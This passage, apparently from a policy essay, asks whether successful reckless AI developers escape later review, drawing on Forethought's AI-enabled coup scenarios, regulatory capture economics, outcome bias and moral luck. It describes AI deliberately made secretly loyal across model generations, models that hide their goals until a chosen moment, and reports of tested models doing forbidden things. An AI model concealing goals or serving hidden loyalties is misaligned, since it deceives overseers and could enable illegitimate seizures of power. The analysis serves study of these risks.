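The fullest account of the fourth level is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors consider such AI far beyond the systems of 2025. They think it is likely enough to plan for, but do not claim it is certain to arrive.

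Even dictators have historically needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, leak, strike or change sides, so a ruler has to keep many of them content. Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, some with only a few battalions, but the plotters still had to persuade those battalions to move and the rest of the army to stay in barracks. Soldiers in mature democracies seldom go along with a coup, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution.

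If AI systems could do all this work, a leader would no longer need to persuade people to do it. This would also weaken reviews, even without a coup. Investigators usually learn what happened inside an organisation from the people who were there, and a project with five human members has few witnesses and perhaps no whistleblower.

Forethought describes three ways in which a small group might get such an advantage.

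An institution's leaders might openly make its AI workforce loyal to themselves. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him, and a crisis might lead the government to deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do if his orders were illegal. Developers would also face pressure to make the systems follow the law, so the robots probably would not be blindly loyal by default. Ambiguous cases, in which the courts and the president disagree about what is legal, are more worrying.

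A chief executive whose researchers are all AI systems could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation would pass the loyalty on to the one after. Years later, the army might buy robots that pass every test but are still loyal to the executive. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals until a chosen moment, though in 2025 such deception was crude, easy to discover and hard to build in without colleagues noticing.

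A few people might keep the best capabilities to themselves. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and fewer people within each project could have full access as AI replaces researchers and security rules exclude others. Such a group might use superhuman hacking to take over military systems that had been loyal until then, or superhuman engineering to build its own weapons. In one scenario, a government lawfully tries to break up an AI company as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders his robot factories to make swarms of small armed drones, which gives him a stronger force than the government's army.

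Parts of this account rest on history, especially that of coups and of rulers' dependence on their followers, but the decisive part is a forecast about machines that did not exist when it was written. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under testing did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, as The Standard notes. This gives a would-be usurper some reason to hesitate, because he would need AI systems that obey him, and nobody has yet shown that they can make very capable ones reliably obedient. The public gets only limited protection from this, since a plotter might not know that his systems were unreliable until they had won him the coup.

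### Rivals, police and voters

A company trying to concentrate power on that scale would face several obstacles. If two or more companies have systems of similar strength, each can help a government detect or resist the others. A company's managers and buildings are also in the territory of a state with police and soldiers. A private army would be hard to hide while building it still required thousands of human workers.

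These obstacles do not always help a review. Rivals keep one another from ruling the country, but if they have all gambled in similar ways, none of them would gain much from a strict inquiry. The state's force is useless if its leaders do not want to use it. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the American elections of November 2026. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash, and adds that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any bill, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him.

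### What could widen a lead

Forethought shares Cotra's worry that a short lead could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. If AI made progress ten times faster for everybody and the best open-weight model still trailed the leader by 93 days, the gap in ability would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If AI sped up only the leader's research, the lag in days would grow too.

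OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to AI development. These are the company's measurements of its own staff and products. They show rapid change in the direction the forecast requires, but do not yet show one laboratory pulling away from the rest.

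Differences in funding may separate the leaders from everyone else before differences in research do. Few organisations can commit $750 billion or more to computing, and Forethought notes that frontier AI has the features of a natural monopoly, because a system is very expensive to develop but serving one more customer costs little. Government policy can also widen the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that limits on chips, together with new defences against copying a model's abilities from its answers, might lengthen China's lag to an estimated nine months. The American firms would remain as close to one another as before, but the open-weight models that a reviewer could run for itself would be weaker.

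A leader can also give up part of its lead. Anthropic's chief executive said in December that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead over Kimi.

### When the maker is a government

A government that gambles on AI already has powers that a company would have to acquire. It commands an army, and in many countries it appoints the prosecutors. If a president orders the release of a dangerous military system and it wins a war, he runs the body with the most power to punish him.

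In a constitutional state, though, the reviewers are partly separate from the people they review. A court can rule against a ministry, a legislature can refuse to fund it, and voters can dismiss the whole cabinet. The 2026 elections suggest that voters could still punish a government partly over AI, although the president kept his office and his veto. So *q* for a government depends less on the state's total power than on whether courts, legislatures and voters stay independent of the people who made the decision.

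AI could erode that independence without a coup. Forethought points out that governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, letting a leader watch more people, prosecute opponents selectively, and replace officials who might refuse an order, including those who run elections. In countries that depend on oil revenue, rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and the same might happen in a state funded by AI profits.

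A state that won a decisive lead over other states would have even less to fear from abroad. No foreign court could enforce a judgment against it, and rival governments could restrain it only by keeping up. They might do that by stealing its models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the trained models of American companies. Theft has drawbacks as a check on a reckless winner, since it puts the dangerous system in more hands.

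### When the state takes over the winner

A government might also let a company take the risk and then acquire what it builds. In June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public fund.

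Part-ownership might give officials better information about the firm, but it also gives them a reason to treat it leniently. If the state owns a fifth of a company and fines it $100 billion, the value of the state's own shares falls by about $20 billion, so the state gains only about $80 billion. Taxes already create some of the same conflict, because a government loses revenue when a profitable company shrinks.

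Full nationalisation could punish or reward a company's owners. At the price of its first share sale, Anthropic's chief executive and six co-founders together held nearly $150 billion of its stock. A state that bought the company at that price would pay them in full, however reckless or careful they had been. If it confiscated the shares, it would impose an enormous penalty after the fact, but an indiscriminate one unless somebody had first judged the company's conduct. Once the state owned the system, it would also have little reason to publicise the dangers that the previous owners had ignored.

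There are still serious arguments for nationalization. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, observing that every great technological change prompts calls for central control. Forethought finds merit in both positions. A single state project might race less, invest more in safety and guard its models better. But its systems would be far ahead of everyone else's, so nobody outside could audit them, and the army would depend on one supplier. The project would have reached the third level by design, and whoever ran it would be closer to the fourth than any company is now.

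The evidence firmly supports the first two of the four levels, since AI developers have gained leads of some months over open-weight models and have become extremely rich. The third level is plausible but has not clearly happened. The fourth is a forecast that depends on machines much better than those of 2026 and on rivals and governments failing to keep up. The evidence so far supports the second premise in its modest form, that success brings wealth, but the form that the strong claim needs is unproven. Directors who expect to reach the fourth level may still discount a later sanction, because deterrence depends on what they believe.

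## How wealth and power can defeat a later review

Wealth alone does not cancel a penalty, so the third premise is true only if a winner can use its money or power to prevent a later review or make it ineffective. It could capture the reviewers, delay the case, rewrite the law, or become so useful that the reviewers are afraid to punish it.

### Capture, delay, new laws and dependence

The classic account of *capture*, in which reviewers come to serve those they review, is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). A political party needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Stigler estimated that American limits on oil imports cost the public $5 billion a year or more, but each voter's share was too small to be worth learning about, while the oil industry had a strong incentive to follow the issue. A legislator who refused ten large industries their favours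 could expect them to work for "a more complaisant successor". Industries can also reward helpful legislators without bribing them. Stigler suspected that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone hires lawyers, which lets a grateful company send business to a congressman's firm. A successful AI developer could also hire an agency's best engineers, or become the regulator's only source of information about how its systems work.

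*Delay* weakens the case without changing the reviewers. Witnesses move away or forget, and a *time bar* (a legal deadline after which a court can no longer hear a claim) may pass. Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, points out that a firm can also settle for a small sum with a victim who needs the money soon. Delay especially helps a growing firm. If the invented firm doubles in value every year, a fine equal to everything it owned at the time of the release would take only an eighth of its wealth three years later.

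A winner may also get the law rewritten. A legislature can narrow an offence, cap damages or pass an amnesty, and a president can pardon. Stigler gives an example from the early days of trucking, when railways feared the new competition. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

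*Dependence* protects the winner without any action on its part. If the state cannot do without what the winner supplies, even honest reviewers would hurt the state by using their powers.

These routes can reinforce one another. Delaying a review gives a winner time to grow, and as it grows it has more money to spend on legislators and more customers who cannot do without it.

### What it costs to escape

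The economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, treat escape from liability as something a firm buys. They argue that the United States, which had left most important commercial disputes to the courts, set up so many regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917 because large companies had learned to subvert the courts through bribery, intimidation and delay.

Suppose a railway has scale *S*, measured in units of business. Proper precautions cost *C* per unit, or *SC* in all, and reduce the chance of an accident from *P1* to *P2*. An accident does harm of *D* per unit. Precautions are worth taking if the expected harm they prevent is greater than their cost, that is, if (*P1* − *P2*)*D* is greater than *C*.

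A judge or regulator gains something, *B*, from enforcing the law, perhaps a promotion or the satisfaction of doing an honest job. The railway can make enforcement unpleasant by smearing the official, complaining to superiors, dragging out the case or giving money to political opponents. Once the unpleasantness is as great as *B*, the official gives up. Reaching that point costs the railway *X*. A railway that faces a fine above *X* will spend *X* to escape it, so nobody ever collects more than *X*.

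The fine also has to be big enough to make precautions worthwhile, and how big that is depends on the legal rule.

- Under *regulation*, the railway pays whenever an inspector finds the precautions missing, whether or not there has been an accident. If the inspector notices with probability *p*, the fine must be at least *SC*/*p*.
- Under *negligence*, the railway pays only if an accident happens and the precautions were missing. The fine must be at least *SC*/*P1*.
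- Under *strict liability*, it pays after every accident, however careful it was. Precautions merely cut the chance of paying from *P1* to *P2*, so the fine must be at least *SC*/(*P1* − *P2*).

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that *p* is larger than *P1* because an inspector can often spot missing safety equipment long before its absence causes an accident. Regulation therefore requires the smallest fine. Suppose *C* is 1, *p* is 0.5, *P1* is 0.1, *P2* is 0.05 and *X* is 100.

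| Rule | Smallest fine per unit that works | Scale beyond which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1 / (0.1 − 0.05) = 20 | 5 |
| Negligence | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 10 |
| Regulation | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 50 |

At a scale of 20, the railway would take precautions, which cost it 20, only if it faced a negligence fine of 200. Since it can escape the fine for 100, it prefers to skip precautions and pay to escape if an accident happens, which costs it 10 on average. Regulation still works at this scale, because the railway would rather pay a fine of 60 than pay 100 to escape it, and a one in two chance of that fine costs it 30 on average, more than the precautions. Beyond a scale of 50, no rule works. A railway of scale 100 would have to spend 100 on precautions, while skipping them would cost it at most 50 on average.

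Escape costs the railway 20 per unit of business at a scale of 5, but only 0.2 at a scale of 500. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that some of the great railway systems and trusts may have grown partly to gain this advantage.

The results depend on when the railway pays to escape the fine. Glaeser and Shleifer describe *X* as an investment that a firm makes before it knows whether there will be an accident, but their thresholds assume that the firm pays only when it faces a fine. If the railway had to pay in advance, regulation and negligence would both work up to a scale of 100, and strict liability up to 50, so regulation would have no advantage over negligence. An AI company that has to build up its influence before a launch must pay for it even if the launch fails, whereas one that can buy protection afterwards, out of its winnings, pays only if it succeeds.

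### Railways, oil and bought judges

Glaeser and Shleifer's evidence comes from the Gilded Age, the decades after the American Civil War. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each acquired judges and legislators who issued orders against the other on request. In the end the New York legislature more or less auctioned the decision, and Gould won by paying larger bribes to more legislators. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd accused Standard Oil of bribing and intimidating witnesses, pressuring judges and legislators, and stealing and destroying evidence. When a young prosecutor in St Louis began to jail corrupt officials of both parties, the local political machine planned to send witnesses out of town and pay them to stay there until the grand jury had gone home.

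The law could favour companies without any bribery. In 1866 a New York appeal court decided that a railway that started a fire had to pay only for the house next to it, not for the others the fire destroyed. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the railway might face a liability that "no private fortune could be adequate" to meet. The judgment-proof problem, that a defendant may be unable to pay the damages it owes, thus became a defence. In Glaeser and Shleifer's history, this case comes closest to escape through dependence, because the court refused to impose a penalty that might ruin a useful company.

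Families of workers who died in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and roughly 40% received nothing. Subversion explains only part of this, because the courts openly held that a family had to prove the company was negligent, and that a mistake by the victim or a fellow worker cleared the company.

Companies had also grown enormously. A large though incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000, but by 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million. One modest railway in Boston employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government.

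All this shows that rich companies could defeat courts, and often did. It is weaker evidence that their chance of doing so rose steadily with size, as the model requires. Much of the evidence comes from muckrakers, journalists who sold magazines by attacking big business, and nobody measured *X* or compared similar cases against large and small defendants. Glaeser and Shleifer say the exact mechanism of subversion does not matter for their purposes. It matters more for AI, because a rule that stops bribery would do nothing about dependence.

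### Why a huge fine may not help

Under Becker's theory, a state could save money by employing fewer inspectors and raising the fines to match. Glaeser and Shleifer call this the "boil them in oil" approach and argue that it rarely works, because people who face a terrible penalty will spend heavily to avoid it.

For example, a fine of 60 and a one in two chance of detection give the railway of scale 20 an average penalty of 30, which is enough to make it take precautions. If the state cuts the chance of detection to one in ten and raises the fine to 300, the average penalty would still be 30 if the railway paid the fine. But the railway can escape any fine by spending 100, so it expects to lose only 10 and skips the precautions.

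Glaeser and Shleifer go further and say that raising fines makes good conduct less likely. Their own model does not show this, because the harm in it comes from getting rid of the inspectors. If the chance of detection stays the same, raising a fine above *X* changes nothing except that the firm now spends its money on escaping the fine.

Their modern example is a fugitive financier who, they say, offered the American government $100 million to settle the charges against him. The Justice Department refused because it wanted him to stand trial and go to prison. President Clinton later pardoned him, after his former wife gave a few million dollars to the president's library. The timing does not prove a bargain, but the case shows that a pardon could cost far less than a penalty.

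The cost of escaping a fine also limits what a court can do to an AI winner. The example maker, with assets of $200 billion and a prize of $50 billion, expected to gain $25 billion from its launch. Since it has a 0.9 chance of success, it would hold back if success were sure to bring a fine of about $28 billion. If it can escape any fine for less than that, no fine will deter it. For a prize of $500 billion, escape would have to cost at least $478 billion for a fine to deter the maker. It is hard to imagine anyone spending that much on lawyers, lobbyists and campaign donations. So at that scale, a later sanction works only if some reviewers would not yield for any sum the winner could pay. In the model, this would mean a very large *B*.

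### Regulators can be captured too

Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that regulation replaced the courts because it was harder to subvert. Stigler, however, thought that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. Shleifer concedes that regulators "often suffer from far deeper problems than courts".

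Thomas and Thomas (2022), in *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, reject the general claim that regulation is better. They argue that courts and regulators are both open to subversion, and that it matters more whether power is dispersed and contested or concentrated and unchallenged. Glaeser and Shleifer had partly answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that people around 1900 worried far more about corrupt judges than about officials who hoped for jobs in industry, and that concern about those officials grew only after concern about judges had faded. This is a reasonable defence of the reforms of that time, but it gives little indication of which institution would better withstand an AI company today.

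Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* collects essays by scholars who admire Stigler's theory but doubt its reach. Cary Coglianese finds the theory hard to reconcile with the 1970s and early 1980s, when the United States abolished much of the regulation that had protected truckers and airlines and adopted a good deal of environmental and consumer regulation that business did not want. Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work, thinks industries usually fight new regulation but play a large part in running it after they lose. If he is right, wealth is more useful for softening a review than for preventing one.

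Daniel Carpenter adds that people often diagnose capture too quickly. A regulator has more data on an old firm than on a new one, so it may reasonably trust the old firm more, which looks like favouritism. An AI regulator that approved an established developer's models faster than a newcomer's might be doing so for this reason. But capture could also take a less obvious form, which Carpenter calls "corrosive", in which an agency weakens a good rule when applying it.

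The case for regulation over liability has another weakness when applied to AI. In the model, regulation resists subversion because precautions are cheap and fines can be small. But the proper precaution for an AI developer might be to wait a year while a rival goes ahead, and *C* would then include the lost lead. If *C* were 20 instead of 1, the smallest regulatory fine would be 40 per unit, and regulation would fail beyond a scale of 2.5. Developers would also have good reason to capture an agency that can block a launch worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

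A regulator that cannot control large firms may pick on small ones instead. In 1992 Russia set up a commission to deal with industrial monopolies. It could not stand up to the big enterprises and soon began listing small firms such as bakeries as potential monopolists. Many of them had to pay bribes to get off the list. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a state whose courts and regulators are both very weak should do nothing, because rules would only add the cost of subverting them. Even a strong state can regulate too much. If *D* is 30 and precautions make no difference at half of all firms, forcing every firm to take them costs 1 per unit and prevents only 0.75 of harm.

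In the journal version of *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) also consider combining lawsuits with regulation, so that a firm has two enforcers to defeat. This may not help much. If each enforcer costs the railway 100 to defeat, adding a negligence fine to the regulatory fine raises the scale at which enforcement fails only from 50 to 60.

### Rivals and public anger

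The railway's opponents have no effect on *X* in this model. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2002) models a corrupt court in which the opponent's power does affect the ruling. The judge gets some value from ruling correctly, and each side has some power to punish a judge who takes its bribe and then rules against it. A guilty defendant wins only if his power exceeds the victim's power plus the value the judge places on ruling correctly.

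Suppose this value is 30 and the defendant's power is 60. Against a customer with a power of 10, the defendant wins, and the bribe costs him 40. Against a rival company with a power of 50, he would need more than 80, so he loses. The customer can foresee this and may never sue, which gives the defendant more reason to harm him. Glaeser and colleagues find that such harm becomes more attractive as the stakes grow, because the gain rises with the stakes and the bribe does not.

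So a successful AI company could be safe from its customers and still be in danger from another AI company. But a fight between equally powerful companies does not always lead to justice, and in the battle over the Erie railroad it led to higher bribes. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that officials can sell the decision in such a fight to the higher bidder, so *X* rises with the size of the firms.

*X* could also rise because large firms attract more attention. A prosecutor who takes on the world's richest company may become famous, and voters may punish a politician who protects it. Stigler expected legislation to cost a larger industry more, because it asks for costlier favours and provokes more opposition. But he expected this cost to increase more slowly than the industry's size.

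The results depend heavily on how much more slowly *X* grows than scale. Suppose that *X* is 100 for a railway of scale 5 and doubles each time the scale quadruples. Strict liability still fails beyond 5, but negligence works up to 20 instead of 10, and regulation up to 500 instead of 50. If *X* grew exactly in proportion to scale, a rule that worked on a small firm would work on a giant one. If it grew faster than that, giant firms would be easier to punish than small ones, and the weak claim would be false.

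American history gives some support to the idea that scrutiny grows, since the public eventually turned on the great companies. Congress set up a commission to regulate the railways in 1887 and restricted trusts in 1890, magazines such as *McClure's* profited from attacking industry, and Theodore Roosevelt campaigned against the corruption of the courts. But Glaeser and Shleifer think that these reforms came years, possibly decades, after companies had grown large enough to need them. A delay that long might give an AI winner enough time to escape review.

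Peltzman describes how suddenly such protection can collapse. In 1971 he was on the staff of President Nixon's economic advisers, who wanted more competition in trucking and rail freight. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, told them to drop the idea because most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. Ford became president three years later. By then inflation was rising and the collapse of a large railway was costing the government billions, and he wanted a bill within 18 months. Within about five years, the whole 1971 programme was law. The truckers lost because their protection had become too expensive for everyone else, and an AI winner's immunity might end the same way.

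### When the model would describe an AI winner

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a railway either has an accident or avoids one, but it cannot win anything and is the same size afterwards. Several conditions would have to hold before the model could describe an AI maker that escapes punishment because it succeeded.

The maker can be held liable only if somebody has a claim against it. If it took a gamble that happened to harm nobody, neither liability rule gives anyone a claim, so the maker has no liability to escape unless the law also fines the failure to take precautions.

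The resources needed to escape review must also grow more slowly than the winner's gains. This is plausible if the obstacle is a few officials who want money or jobs. It is less plausible if the winner has to defeat courts, state governments, foreign regulators and the next administration one after another, because it must spend resources on each and a single failure may be enough to expose it.

Dependence on the firm removes that obstacle. In the model, a firm normally has to spend money to make enforcement hurt a minister. But if enforcement is worth 10 to him and he would lose 30 by stopping the firm's tax software, he gives up without the firm spending anything, so *X* is zero. If the penalty left the software running, the firm would have to spend money again to deter him.

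Finally, the maker must know roughly what escape will cost before it launches, whereas a real developer can only guess how courts and voters will treat it after an unprecedented success. Suppose the maker with a prize of $50 billion faces a fine of $100 billion if it wins. If it knew it could escape for $10 billion, it would launch. If it thought escape was equally likely to cost $10 billion or $1,000 billion, it would expect to lose about $50 billion on average, twice what it hoped to gain, and would hold back. It would launch only if it put the chance of a cheap escape above about 80%.

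## How a good outcome changes the verdict on a reckless decision

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the judge knows that the railway skipped its precautions, so the railway has to bribe him or wear him down. The makers of a successful transformative AI may not need to do either, because an honest judge who looks back at a launch that made almost everybody richer may conclude that it was a good decision.

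### Judging decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 American students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that it had failed and the man had died.

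The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the result was no evidence of how well he had thought. Each student rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, a good result raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points across seven such pairs of cases. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias in their ratings.

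Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a company that also wants to make the next decision. Students imagined a partner choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with each of them winning $20 for a red card. Half of one deck was red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. When the partner tried the mystery deck first and won both rounds, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again, and one became less willing. When the partner lost both rounds, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The partner switched decks after the first round in both cases, which made sense after a loss but not after a win, so the losing partner had arguably chosen better.

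Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the main finding with a much larger sample in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They described the heart operation to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version, as a real reviewer would. Participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.1 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they also rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought that it should count, so they would see nothing to correct in their ratings.

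Neither study included a version that left out the result, so it is unclear whether success improves people's view of a decision or failure worsens it. If the difference comes mostly from failure, people who succeed get roughly the verdict they would have got anyway, and the injustice falls mainly on the unlucky. The heart operation was also a reasonable gamble, unlike an AI launch with a one in ten chance of killing a million people. For decisions that people already dislike, the evidence is mixed. Baron and Hershey's students disapproved of a physician who, on the odds given, was wrong to skip a cancer test. On a scale from −30 to 30, a good result raised his rating from −9.3 to −1.0 in one experiment, but only from −11.0 to −10.5 when other students rated the same case.

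Evidence for a similar bias in moral judgements is also weaker. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes a failed attempt to repeat a finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems. A lucky AI company might find it easier to persuade people that its launch was a wise decision than an ethical one.

The bias can also hurt careful makers. If judges infer carelessness from every disaster, a negligence rule becomes strict liability in practice. The example maker with $270 billion in assets would then stop running its tests.

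### What a result can reveal

Baron and Hershey accept that judging a decision by its results is sensible when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. An AI company may well have such a motive, but a success and a failure are not equally informative.

Suppose a committee cannot find out whether the firm's testers had put the danger at 10% or at 1%, and thinks the two equally likely. If the system causes a disaster, the committee should be about 91% confident that the figure was 10%, because a disaster is ten times as likely at 10% as at 1%. If nothing happens, its confidence should fall only from 50% to about 48%, so one safe launch is almost no evidence of care. After ten safe launches in a row, the committee should still think there is a 28% chance that the danger was 10% each time.

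If the danger really was one in ten, nothing would go wrong nine times out of ten, so a good outcome would not prove the testers wrong, though the firm's defenders would probably say it did. The testers' memo is much better evidence of the danger than the result is, but someone has to look for it. Baron and Hershey remark that societies do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

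### Near misses that look like successes

A success can include a near miss, as when engineers shut down an escaping system with minutes to spare. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed.

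In a second set of studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They seem to have felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. So a near miss can both spare the people responsible from blame and encourage more risk-taking.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. A successful AI company would have good reason to prefer the first description, and its own staff would usually be the first to describe what happened.

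Even people with a strong interest in safety overlook some near misses. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines changed their procedures after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk. Even so, Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. Organisations can get somewhat better at this, since BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

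### Should luck matter?

Judging a reckless decision less harshly because it turned out well is a mistake only if luck should make no difference, and philosophers disagree about that. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named the problem *moral luck* in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel describes a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. If he kills pedestrians there, people blame him severely. If the pavement is empty, they blame him far less, although he did the same thing. Yet most people also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. Nagel thought people held both convictions too deeply to give up either one easily.

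Suppose two AI companies receive the same test report and both launch their systems. One system escapes and kills a million people, and the other makes its owners rich. The two boards knew, wanted and did the same things. If punishment is a response to conduct, it is hard to see how one board could deserve prison and the other praise.

There are also good reasons to treat the two companies differently. The unlucky company owes compensation to a million families, while the lucky one has nobody to compensate. The unlucky company has also killed people, and one may think, like some of the students whose views appear in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), that what someone succeeds in doing determines what he is guilty of. Deaths are also much easier to prove than a probability. A state that punished people for dangers that never materialised would have to rely on disputed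 estimates, and a hostile prosecutor could find an alarming estimate for almost any new technology.

A reduced penalty for harmless outcomes can also be useful. *Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (Lewis 1989) considers the argument that if a failed attempt at murder carried the full penalty, someone who had missed would have nothing to lose by trying again. Similarly, an AI company that had already launched a system recklessly would have more reason to watch it, and to shut it down at the first sign of trouble, if preventing a disaster reduced the company's penalty.

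Separating compensation from punishment resolves part of the disagreement. The unlucky company should pay for the harm it did, and both companies could pay a penalty for their recklessness. The lucky company would then still pay something, though much less.

Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons his family to make great art in Tahiti, though he cannot know whether he will succeed. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, and that even success might not justify it to the people Gauguin left behind. If an AI company's reckless gamble succeeds, its directors might likewise look back with a clear conscience, while the outsiders they endangered might still have a fair complaint.

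### Who can forgive the risk?

Perhaps those outsiders do not want to complain. In the strongest version of this view, a reckless launch wrongs the people it endangers, and they are all still alive and can speak for themselves. They know more than they did before the launch, including what the system is good for. Some may have been ill, and would gladly have accepted a one in ten risk of disaster for the cure it found. If they decide, with full information, that they would rather thank the company than punish it, a court that overruled them would be protecting them from a wrong they do not think they suffered.

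The argument that the public can forgive a reckless launch afterwards is serious, but people can forgive only the risk to themselves. A majority cannot forgive on behalf of a child, or a neighbour who gained nothing. If ten countries each allowed such a launch, we would expect a million people to die in one of them and the citizens of the other nine to be free to forgive it. The dead, who could have objected most strongly, would have no vote, so the opinions of the other nine countries' citizens are little evidence of whether the risk was fair.

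Forgiveness also affects the next decision. A maker that can count on it after every success faces the same incentives as one that can buy its judges, because in both cases *q*, its chance of having to answer for its decision, is zero. The public might reduce the damage by insisting on a full account and an official verdict before forgiving anything, which would at least satisfy the first two of Bovens's three conditions.

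Even a fair-minded public is not an impartial reviewer. A judge who owned shares in the company would have to step aside, but after a transformative success nearly everyone might own shares or depend on the system for a job or a pension. This conflict of interest could arise without anyone trying to influence them. People's standards may also shift, since those who grew up with the technology would find it hard to imagine having refused it. Many of them might learn about the original decision by asking the company's own system.

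A change of mind can reflect learning, because people who have lived with a technology for ten years know things about it that its first critics could not. But learning is hard to tell from influence when the same company supplied the benefits and much of the information. One test would be to show reviewers the file as it stood on the day of the launch and hide what happened next. Hiding the outcome is easy for an unknown patient's heart operation but impossible for an event that changed the world. Aiyer and colleagues cite evidence that people show less outcome bias if they first consider the decision-maker's intentions, so a reviewer could begin with the memo and the minutes. But Baron and Hershey warn that understanding the bias is not enough to remove it.

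These arguments apply differently to the three kinds of dangerous success. The case for forgiveness is strongest for the lucky gamble, where everyone may have gained. It is much weaker for the firm that let fraud empty a few million savings accounts. Those victims were harmed, and customers who enjoyed cheap software cannot forgive a theft from somebody else, though gratitude may still lead them to say the benefits justified it.

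In a seizure of power, the success is itself the harm. Courts usually punish murder more severely than attempted murder, and by the same reasoning they would punish a successful coup more severely than a failed one. In reality only the failed plotters go to prison, because the successful ones appoint the judges. The new rulers' later popularity cannot settle whether the coup was justified, because they influence what people hear and what they dare to say.

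### Crimes without a victim

The law sometimes punishes people whose actions have caused no harm. Police arrest drunk drivers who have hit nobody, and courts imprison people for attempted murder. However, an attempt charge generally requires intent to commit the crime, so it would cover plotters but not directors who sincerely hoped nobody would die.

The closest crime to the invented firm's launch is probably reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code of 1962, a model law that many American states have drawn on, makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one is hurt. Recklessness there means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The testers' memo would be strong evidence that the directors knew of the risk. But a jury would also have to find the risk unjustifiable, and jurors who had enjoyed the benefits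 for years might be reluctant to do so. Even a conviction would carry at most a year in prison, because the Code treats the offence as a misdemeanour however many people were endangered.

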